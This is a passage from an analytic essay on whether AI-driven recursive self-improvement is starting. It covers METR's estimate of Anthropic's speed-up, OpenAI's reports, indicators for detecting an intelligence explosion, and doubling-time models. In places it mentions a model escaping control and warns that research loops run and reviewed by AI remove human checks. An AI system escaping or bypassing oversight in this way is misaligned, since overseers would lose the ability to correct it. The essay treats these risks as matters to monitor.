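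Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption lags decades behind capability where mistakes could do serious harm, because institutions and regulators move slowly. People can also be slow to adopt a better tool that is one click away. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan on ChatGPT's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI reported that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users used them each day.

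In the latest version of the view, a July keynote titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it.

In September Narayanan responded to the Anthropic chart that showed AI completing a growing share of the firm's research with only high-level supervision. He argued that people were treating several different achievements as one. A firm can hand a task to AI without fully automating it, automate every task without automating the whole research process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Faster progress also doesn't have to be self-reinforcing, and self-improvement doesn't have to become an explosion.

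Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering. AI can now write nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, they release software moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. A year earlier, many people expected that this capability would make output explode and engineers obsolete. Narayanan expects much the same outcome when AI can do nearly every research task, because people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

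He also warns that researchers can produce more without learning more. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If everyone relies on similar models, their ideas may also become more alike. An AI firm could see its researchers' output rise every month and find out only much later whether they had discovered anything important.

Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would delay AI's effect on jobs and growth, but an intelligence explosion would begin inside a few firms that adopt their own tools very quickly. A model could also escape control, or help a criminal, long before most businesses had worked out how to use it. The part of Narayanan's argument that applies inside these firms is his claim that people will remain a bottleneck there, though he does not treat this as guaranteed. He thinks the bottleneck keeps people in control,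 and suggests that regulators concentrate on research loops that run without people.

### Growth of 2% a year

Many economists take an outside view of AI, judging it by the record of similar technologies instead of by its own details. Cotra described their view to 80,000 Hours, though she leans towards the other side. The most advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for the last 100 to 150 years. Electricity, television, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none visibly raised growth. Economists often infer that new technologies keep growth at 2%, and that it would have slowed without them. AI would then be the next technology that keeps growth going, much as Naam thinks better AI may be needed to keep AI research going.

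Some people who hold this view also expect AGI soon. At a panel Cotra sat on in New York, about seven in ten people thought AI would probably be able to do everything humans can by 2030, and eight in ten thought it would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. When she asked how both could be true, some of them switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

Wiblin said that some informed people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth at its peak, while others expect growth of 1,000% a year or more. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one growing at 1,000% becomes 11 times as large in a single year.

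Each side can explain why the other is mistaken. The sceptics say that people are always predicting a revolution in growth, and that someone could have told an equally convincing story about television or computers. A detailed story about how AI will build robots, which will build more robots, leaves out delays that nobody has thought of yet. Cotra cites Hofstadter's law, that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. A sceptic can therefore reasonably reject a story without finding a mistake in it. Lambert (2026) adds in *Where I stand on RSI* that the competitive AI scene in San Francisco amplifies any worry about AI, and that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule.

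This kind of doubt can go too far. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls forecasts of smarter-than-human AI by 2030 baseless because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would have to carry out to build something smarter than us. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by the same standard, nobody could forecast any invention without already knowing how to make it.

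People who expect an explosion look at a longer history. Cotra puts growth in 3000 BC at perhaps 0.1% a year, which would double an economy in about 700 years. The usual explanation for the acceleration since then is that more people had more ideas, better ideas produced more food, and more food supported more people. If AI and robots could do all the work of making more AI and robots, a similar loop could run much faster because it wouldn't depend on children growing up. Sceptics answer that estimates for ancient economies are too unreliable to use. That's a fair complaint, but both sides accept that the Industrial Revolution raised growth from well below 1% to about 2%, so there is little reason to treat 2% as fixed.

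They also think sceptics use the word "bottleneck" too freely. When they examine a particular delay, they often find that it would lower growth from some extreme peak but not hold it to 2%, or even to 10%. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, expected limited computing and long training runs to slow AI research. But they found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which, contrary to Naam's conclusion, would make the loop strong enough to accelerate.

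The record of 2% growth is better evidence about the economy than about AI research. A firm could speed up its own research tenfold for a year without visibly affecting national output, so steady growth would be no reason to think an explosion had not started. The record is still evidence against the view that the whole world will change within months of a breakthrough.

### The results of autumn 2026

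OpenAI has published the best evidence for the sceptics. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the firm had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI added that its overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of research activity, and that people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

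On November 18 OpenAI published a second report under the same title. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks that involved inference, the running of a finished model. Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

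The new data repeated the pattern Naam had described. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI researchers' use of AI had grown by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 took this as evidence against METR's finding that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic, because OpenAI's models are not far behind and it should have seen a similar effect.

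Three days after OpenAI's report, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation from benchmarks implied that by September the best AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. He calculated that this was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own work, about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, about 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

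Those numbers are so low partly because 80% is a demanding standard. OpenAI's agents succeeded 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, so their time horizon at the usual 50% standard is probably closer to two hours than to 12 minutes. A research team can still benefit from an agent that fails half the time if its failures are easy to spot. Naam's critics also raised the problem of impossible tasks. If more than a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand over are impossible, no AI will ever reach 80%. The gap between benchmarks and real work looks genuine, but its size depends a lot on how it is measured.

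Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration has held up less well. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, two economists who also doubt that an explosion is likely, accept that AI progress has accelerated. They argue that each step forward has taken more resources than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. In his November post, Naam acknowledged that METR had found an acceleration there and listed the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead of other firms, which would explain why OpenAI's data looks so different.

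This doesn't refute Naam's main argument. A firm could double its pace once with AI's help, then stay at the new pace or slow down again as the problems got harder. His estimate of the loop's strength is wrong only if the pace keeps rising without a matching rise in spending, and a few months of data are too little to tell whether that is happening.

Mathematics is a harder case for Smith's argument. OpenAI had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven with a million-dollar prize, and many people credited a large swarm of agents. Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics. In both, AI can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and where that is possible it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects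 superintelligence by 2030, although he agrees with sceptics that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

The comparison with mathematics depends on how much compute AI needs to check its own research. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but a firm may have to train a large model to find out whether a new training method works. Patel's comparison is good if small experiments predict the results of large ones well. Otherwise, a million agents would still have to wait for the same hardware.

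Narayanan's prediction of no sudden break has held so far, but it was about what would happen once AI did nearly all research tasks, and no firm has reached that point. In the Anthropic chart he discussed, the share of work at the highest level of automation was still zero. His expectation of slow adoption has more support. The economist Noah Smith, writing on his blog Noahpinion, thinks AGI is already here but that the world "remains much the same".

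### What a sceptical foundation or firm should do

A foundation that finds all this convincing still has to plan for very capable AI. Smith suspects that explosions are the wrong thing to argue about, and points out that even at its present rate of progress, AI is on course to become far better than people at most things. So a sceptic has good reason to fund protection that is useful at any speed of progress, such as secure hospital software or early detection of new diseases.

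Buying things that are worth having anyway can appeal even to someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely, because it lowers the break-even probability. If a false alarm loses 1 and a late start loses 9, as before, spending makes sense above a probability of 10%. If four-fifths of the money goes to things worth having anyway, a false alarm loses only 0.2, and the break-even probability falls to about 2%. Someone who puts the chance at 5% should then pay for the hospital software but not for a warehouse of processors that would be nearly worthless without an explosion.

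The foundation should keep the rest of its money easy to move, avoiding long computing contracts and large bets on AI shares, so that it can still pay for malaria treatment if AI progress slows. But if the sceptics are wrong, a fund with no AI shares could afford much less AI labour. A sceptical firm would keep building better models rather than give up its lead. But on Narayanan's view, it should also keep people involved at enough points to oversee the research, and spend properly on AI control and on helping people understand what the systems are doing.

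Sceptics also want evidence that does not come only from firms with something to sell. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, and that Anthropic hoped its share sale would value it at $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons to have someone else check METR's estimate, though they don't show that it is wrong. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and wants AI firms to compete to publish the most. OpenAI's two reports show that a leading firm can publish a lot.

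Until other firms do the same, they can decide when a foundation that waits for public proof finds out. The foundation could limit the damage by writing down now which results would make it start spending. For example, it might act if agents at any leading firm could reliably finish a full day's research task, or if the number of experiments at OpenAI began to rise in step with its use of AI.

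## Whether the start of an explosion can be detected

A foundation that writes down in advance what would make it start spending needs evidence that is early enough to be useful and strong enough to persuade its board. Ajeya Cotra pointed out to 80,000 Hours that getting both is hard because the most convincing evidence comes last.

The earliest signs of an intelligence explosion are weak evidence of one. A new model first gets higher scores on tests. Researchers then hand it more of their work, the work goes faster, discoveries come sooner and the next model arrives ahead of schedule. A firm has the test scores within days, but a model can do well on tests and make little difference to research. A faster pace of discovery is much stronger evidence, since that is mostly what an explosion is. But discoveries come irregularly, so it takes months to tell a faster pace from a lucky run.

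Here are the main indicators, roughly from earliest to latest:

| Indicator | When it appears | How convincing it is | What could mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Days after training | Weak | Tests leave out much of a researcher's work |
| Time horizon | Weeks after training | Weak to moderate | Few tasks are long enough for the best models |
| Share of code written by AI | Once staff adopt a tool | Weak | More code is not the same as more research |
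| Share of work AI both does and reviews | Once staff trust the tool | Moderate | A firm can raise it by checking less |
| Controlled trials | Months after release | Strong, for the tasks in the trial | People refuse to work without AI |
| Pace of discovery | Last | Strongest | Hardware and staff numbers grow too |

A single good measurement can't distinguish an intelligence explosion from a one-off speed-up that fits Ramez Naam's view, so a foundation would need at least two measurements, taken some months apart.

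### Test scores and time horizons

Benchmarks are good for telling which of two models is better but poor for measuring how much better it is. A model that goes from 40% to 50% gains ten points and eliminates a sixth of its errors. One that goes from 90% to 95% gains five points and eliminates half its errors. Progress from the first step to the second has slowed if measured in points, but sped up if measured by the share of errors eliminated. The choice of measure matters a great deal to anyone looking for an acceleration, though hardly to a customer choosing a model.

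Time horizons measure AI ability by how long tasks take people. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on tasks, then estimated the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. Most readers can picture an hour's work more easily than ten points on a test, though a task that takes twice as long isn't always twice as hard.

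Detection is difficult because the best models outgrow the tasks used to test them. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March, METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test was nearly saturated. METR had few very long tasks, and it had often guessed how long people would need for them. The model might therefore have been barely better than the last one, or it might already have passed Cotra's forecast for December.

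METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. On November 20, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. It also reported that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers were easy to check. Cotra puts the growth in time horizons from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than fourfold a year.

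Even a sudden change in this trend could easily take four to six months to confirm, because a single estimate can be wrong by a factor of two or more. If the doubling time halved tomorrow to 1.8 months, the best models would be at twice the level of the old trend after 3.6 months, and three times after 5.7 months. Waiting to be sure would use up most of a six-month response time.

Tasks with clear answers may also be the wrong ones to watch. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report by MIT Technology Review on two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Firms find it much harder to train models for work that takes months to judge, such as choosing a new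 research direction. If people remain a bottleneck in AI research, as Arvind Narayanan expects, work like this will probably be the reason. A model that designed even a few evaluations METR wanted to use might therefore be a more important sign than another doubling of the time horizon.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models were already improving on tasks that are hard to score, and that they matched or beat most of the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

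### What eight times as much code is worth

Alphabet says AI generates half of the new code at Google. The share of code that AI writes was a useful indicator while it was low, but it can't go above 100%, and at many companies it is already close. The total amount of code has no such limit. At Anthropic, it was steady from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting it for an engineer to paste in. By the second quarter of 2026 it had increased eightfold, though Anthropic says this overstates the gain in productivity.

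Thomas Kwa, one of the METR researchers who devised the time horizon, tried to work out how large the real gain was. In his simplest model, research needs code and everything else (thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues), and before AI each took about half of a researcher's time. Research output is then

output = code^0.5 × everything else^0.5

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Each extra piece of code adds less than the one before, because the amount of thinking hasn't increased with it.

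Nobody knows how well extra code can make up for a lack of everything else, but Kwa found that this hardly changes the estimate, which stays within about 3% of 2.8 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have little reason to write eight times as much unless AI had made it extremely quick to write, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would now spend nearly all day writing it, so some of the extra code would come from extra hours and AI would have sped up the coding itself by less. The estimate assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code simply because they enjoy doing it with AI.

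Faster researchers still have to share the same hardware for experiments. Kwa uses an estimate that the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55, so making researchers 2.8 times faster makes research only about 1.8 times faster. Some of the code also adds nothing, so the table applies his formulas to different views of how much of it is useful.

| View of the extra code | Increase in useful code | Increase in researchers' speed | Increase in pace of research |
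|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is as useful as the old code | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code has little value | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The 1.83 is a rough central estimate from a METR trial with weaker AI. The last row is based on an objection from one of Kwa's colleagues. Kwa thought that coding agents had probably made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, but others at METR disagreed.

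By his formula, researchers would need to be about 3.5 times faster to double the pace of research. Cotra's figure of about ten is higher mainly because she asked what it would take to double the progress of AI capabilities as a whole, and because she allowed for ideas getting harder to find.

The trend in code output is probably more useful than its level for detecting an explosion. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. If AI's wordiness stays about the same, it can't explain the rise between quarters. In Kwa's simplest model, researchers' speed went from 1.6 to 2.4 and then to 2.8 times the old level, so the second increase was about half the size of the first. That doesn't look like a runaway process, though two increases are far too few to rule one out.

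### Work that AI does with little help

AI's share of all research work is harder to measure than the amount of code it writes, but more relevant. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the best such figure so far: the share of Anthropic's work that AI does under only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

This alone would not speed up research very much. If people spent no time on 26% of the work, and the other 74% took as long as before, the same staff would work about 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To work ten times as fast, as Cotra guesses Anthropic's researchers do, they would also have to do the remaining work 7.4 times as fast. AI helps with that work too, so her guess could still be right. But most of the speed-up would then come from work that people still lead, and the 26% would be a poor guide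 to the total speed-up.

The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more striking than the 26% itself. Some people have extrapolated this trend to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. But the easy tasks were probably automated first, and the last quarter of the work may take much longer to automate than the first.

This indicator would be more informative if it counted only work that AI both does and reviews. When AI writes a program and a person has to read every line, research can go no faster than people can read. Once AI does the checking as well, that limit disappears, but the person most likely to notice a problem is no longer involved. A rise in the share of work that AI both does and reviews therefore signals greater danger as well as greater speed. Firms could calculate this share fairly easily, because their systems usually record who wrote and who approved each change to the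 code.

A firm can quickly raise this share by telling its staff to stop reading the code. To know whether AI had become more capable, a foundation would also need to know how many serious mistakes got through. If the share rose from 10% to 60% and mistakes stayed rare, that would suggest a large improvement in AI, but if mistakes rose too, the firm might only have cut back on review to save time.

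### Trials in which some people go without AI

A controlled trial avoids many of these problems. Researchers randomly choose which tasks people may do with AI and compare how long the tasks take. METR ran such a trial in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower.

The slowdown result is now out of date, since AI was much weaker then and some of the developers had little practice with it. But the gap between what people believed and what happened is still a reason to be wary of every figure based on asking staff. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's staff survey in May, it gave the answers little weight, partly because this earlier evidence showed that people misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. The same doubt applies to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff now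 report informally.

In February, METR (2026) described follow-up data on how much AI speeds up software developers. The data pointed towards a speed-up, but many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. A trial that loses those tasks will understate the benefit, and the bias gets worse as AI improves. This kind of evidence is otherwise among the most trustworthy, but it becomes harder to collect as it becomes more important.

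AI firms could run better trials on their own staff, but a firm in a close race is unlikely to take its best tool away from half of its researchers. A less disruptive option would be to give each new model to some randomly chosen teams two weeks before the others. Two weeks is long enough to see whether coding and experiments go faster, but too short to see whether the pace of discovery rises, as it would in an explosion.

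### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of November 5, 2026 is the closest anyone outside a firm has come to measuring that pace. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training hardware, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, which answers part of the worry about its independence, though it did get free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

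METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
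| Range under other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is well above 1, but it covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR has chosen a method. The choice of method matters more at the lower end, where it can reduce the estimate to 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration. METR's overall range for the speed-up is somewhat wider, at about 1.3 to 3.

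Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower result for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other firms do, which would make the two sets of scores hard to compare. If the first explanation is right, the true figure is probably nearer 1.4 than 1.9. A foundation might reasonably plan around a figure between the two.

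METR guessed that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and called the estimate substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old one without AI, instead of 1.9 times. METR also thought that other causes had probably helped to start the acceleration in late 2025, so AI may now be sustaining a faster pace that it only partly created. Cotra points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI.

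According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding as well. Outsiders therefore know METR's answer to the most important question, whether Anthropic has had a single boost or the start of a self-reinforcing process, but can't check it. METR could, however, list the redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

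Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. METR specialises in measuring AI and had examined the firm unusually closely, but it could not say with confidence whether the pace of progress had risen by a third or tripled.

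Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These are some of the best-informed people outside the firms. Access to internal data changed METR's view, which suggests that other careful outsiders without such access may now be underestimating the acceleration too.

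The dates support Cotra's point about late signals. The faster pace began around October 2025, but the public didn't get a good estimate of it until November 2026, 13 months later. Much of that delay was unavoidable, since nobody can compare a year of progress with earlier years until it is nearly over. But in an explosion, the whole takeoff could take less than 13 months.

### Models that outsiders can't test

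Part of the delay comes from models that firms use internally but do not sell. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and had otherwise kept the same pace. That account no longer fits once the internal models are included. The estimate of the speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR added the latest internal models.

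METR's time horizons have the same limitation, because the November 20 update covers only public models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford adds that AI firms can use a model with roughly 10,000 times as much computing as an ordinary customer can. Even an outsider with the same model may therefore have little idea what it can do for the firm that built it.

Model 2, an unreleased system in Anthropic's August risk report, would be easy to miss. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general index, which is about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic specialised it for internal work and left out many general skills.

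This model would barely have stood out on a general benchmark, although it was better at the work that could set off an explosion. A difference of a few points on the test may mean little, since Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview. But an explosion could well begin with a model like this one, which a firm builds to do research and has no commercial reason to release. A foundation that watches only the models on sale might notice nothing until the improved research had produced a much stronger general model.

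Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models makes this problem worse, whatever its benefits for safety. During the pause, outsiders will depend even more on what firms tell them, or on evaluators who have been inside. That alone might make it worthwhile for a foundation to pay for independent evaluators, provided that firms let them in and allow them to publish enough to be useful.

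### The same data, several explanations

Even with better access, the evidence would be hard to interpret. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has warned that rival theories of automated AI research may fit the same data. Someone who expects an explosion can treat Anthropic's doubled pace as its first stage, while someone who agrees with Naam can treat it as a single gain that will fade as the problems get harder. Both theories allow for fast progress in 2026 and differ only on what comes next.

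In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several explanations for the sudden improvement that came with Mythos. One was that Anthropic had built a much bigger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. If so, Anthropic had brought forward some future progress and could not keep up the same rate. A second was that models were learning general skills for working independently, in which case scores on long tasks might keep accelerating. A third was that AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, which would be the start of a feedback loop. Todd did not think the feedback loop was the most likely explanation, but he could not rule out any of them.

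The same difficulty arose earlier, when AI capabilities sped up around the time that firms introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI found that, within a few months, firms had started giving models more computing power to think with, relying more on training by trial and error, and producing models that wrote out their reasoning. Because these changes happened together, their effects are hard to separate. If two of these methods could speed up progress without AI doing the research, another method could do so again.

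Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Progress there stayed steady, perhaps because recent training has not concentrated on such conditions. If so, some of the acceleration on the other measures came from firms training their models for work that resembled the tests. That could still be real progress, since research inside a firm also involves tools and many attempts, but it would be narrower than one would infer from the scores.

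The rival explanations imply different patterns of progress, so more time would help to tell them apart. After a one-off jump in model size, progress should return to roughly its old pace. With a feedback loop, each new generation should arrive sooner, or improve more, without a matching rise in hardware or staff. To see which is happening, a firm would need to follow two or three generations of models and record how much it spent on each. If a new generation arrives every three months, that would take another six to nine months.

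### What to believe after an alarm

How much an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on how likely an explosion seemed beforehand. Take a foundation that gives an explosion a 20% chance. It watches an indicator that would raise an alarm in 80% of the cases where an explosion is starting, and in 20% of the cases where none is (these rates are invented). In 100 such situations, 20 would involve an explosion, and the alarm would go off in 16 of them. It would also go off in 16 of the other 80. So after an alarm, the odds of an explosion are even:

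(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

An indicator that is right four times out of five should leave people less than 80% sure that an explosion has started, because situations without an explosion were four times as common as situations with one.

A 50% chance of an explosion can be enough to justify acting. If a late start is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the foundation should act whenever the chance is above 10%. A foundation that demanded near-certainty would ignore every alarm. When there is no alarm, the chance of an explosion falls to about 6% (4 cases out of 68), which is low enough to wait. The indicator is therefore well worth having, even though half of its alarms are false.

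People who start with different probabilities will still disagree after the same alarm. A sceptic who began at 2% should move to 7.5%, still just below the 10% break-even point, while someone who began at 50% should move to 80%. Neither has made a mistake, and this is one reason why METR's findings have not brought the two sides together.

A second alarm with the same error rates would raise the foundation's estimate from 50% to 80%, and the sceptic's to about 25%, if its errors were independent of the first's. But most of the indicators are closely related. A much larger model would raise benchmark scores, time horizons and the amount of code together, without any feedback loop, so alarms from all three may add little to the first.

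Researchers could roughly estimate how often an indicator gives a false alarm by applying it to past jumps in AI progress that faded. They can't estimate how often it would miss an explosion, because none has happened, so a foundation would have to guess a figure like the invented 80% in the example. If the first explosion came from an unreleased model like Model 2, an indicator based on public models might miss it completely.

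A foundation should choose signs that are unlikely to go wrong for the same reason. If AI can already complete longer tasks, another benchmark record adds little evidence. A rise in the share of work that AI both does and reviews, with no rise in mistakes, would add more. The strongest additional evidence would be a research speed-up at a second firm without extra hardware, confirmed by evaluators who had seen the firm's internal data. The foundation could start drafting contracts at the first sign and save most of its money for the later ones, as long as it expects to have enough time left to act on them.

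## How much time would follow the first clear sign

A foundation that waits for a second or third sign has less time to respond. Whether it would still have enough depends on how long the intelligence explosion lasts, and serious estimates range from days to a decade. The speed depends mainly on how long AI systems take to double the efficiency of their own software, whether each doubling takes less time than the last, and how soon a finished improvement can help produce the next one.

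### How long each doubling takes

Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI can do on a given amount of computing hardware. Eth and Davidson describe its growth with a single number, the returns to software research, or *r*. This is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the work so far, because new research builds on old. A field that doubles its workforce overnight does not double its technology overnight, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*

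To double software efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which is 2 if *r* is 1 and about 1.41 if *r* is 2. The same factor applies every time, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But if AI does the research on a fixed amount of hardware, software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many AI researchers, who get through the same work in half the time. So

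next doubling = last doubling × 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = last doubling × 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The multiplier is about 0.71 at *r* = 2, exactly 1 at *r* = 1 and about 1.35 at *r* = 0.7. This fits the rule in both papers that progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the earlier example of a firm where each doubling took three times as much work as the last, *r* was about 0.63.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

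| *r* | Second doubling | Five doublings (32 times as efficient) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 15.5 years | 510 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 4.9 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

At *r* = 2, the last five doublings take only three months between them.

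Nobody knows which row applies. Davidson and colleagues collect estimates by Epoch AI that put *r* at about 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common type of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for problem-solving programs. These estimates count only efficiency gains, which means getting the same ability from less computing. Research also gives AI new abilities, which raises *r*, while a shortage of hardware for experiments lowers it. After adjusting for both, Davidson and Houlden estimated *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable after allowing for limited computing, a range that covers the whole table. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software research alone could keep accelerating at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

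A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models. AI firms added researchers and hardware at the same time, so it is hard to tell from past data how much of the progress came from each.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as *r*, because every figure in the table is proportional to it. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms become three times as efficient, doubling about every seven and a half months. Six months is therefore a cautious figure for a firm whose AI systems do all the research. If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings at *r* = 2 would take less than seven months.

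The model also gives a rough estimate of the time left to respond. An observer probably needs at least three doublings to tell that they are getting shorter. At *r* = 2, with a first doubling of six months, that takes 13 months and leaves less than seven months before the tenth doubling. If the first doubling takes two months, about two months remain after the third. A milder acceleration is harder to see. At *r* = 1.2, the first three doublings take 6, 5.3 and 4.8 months, and nobody could distinguish those with measurements as rough as METR's. But someone who waited for five doublings to be sure would still have more than a year before the tenth. Uncertain measurements therefore do the most harm in the fastest explosions, although those are also the easiest to recognise.

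An explosion could also run through hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimate that *r* is comfortably above 1 for chip design, perhaps around 4, and also above 1 for chip production once robots can build the factories. When several loops run together, their *r* values add up, so the chance of acceleration rises from about 50% with software alone to 75% with chip design as well, and 90% with chip production too. But acceleration can start from a very slow pace. The human population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million and only 40 to double from 3.2 billion, so for most of history people could not have noticed the acceleration in their lifetimes. An explosion that needed new factories would probably give a foundation years of warning.

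### The time for one round of improvement

At *r* = 2, successive doublings in the model take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, and so on. Their total never exceeds 20.5 months, so software would be infinitely efficient by then. Hardly anyone expects this literally, but a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date suggests that almost all the change will come near the end. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to reach than these models imply.

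The models treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately contributed to the next. In practice AI improves in rounds, because a system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can contribute anything. The paper calls the length of one round the generation time. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, rising by a larger percentage every month, but it cannot become infinite by any date.

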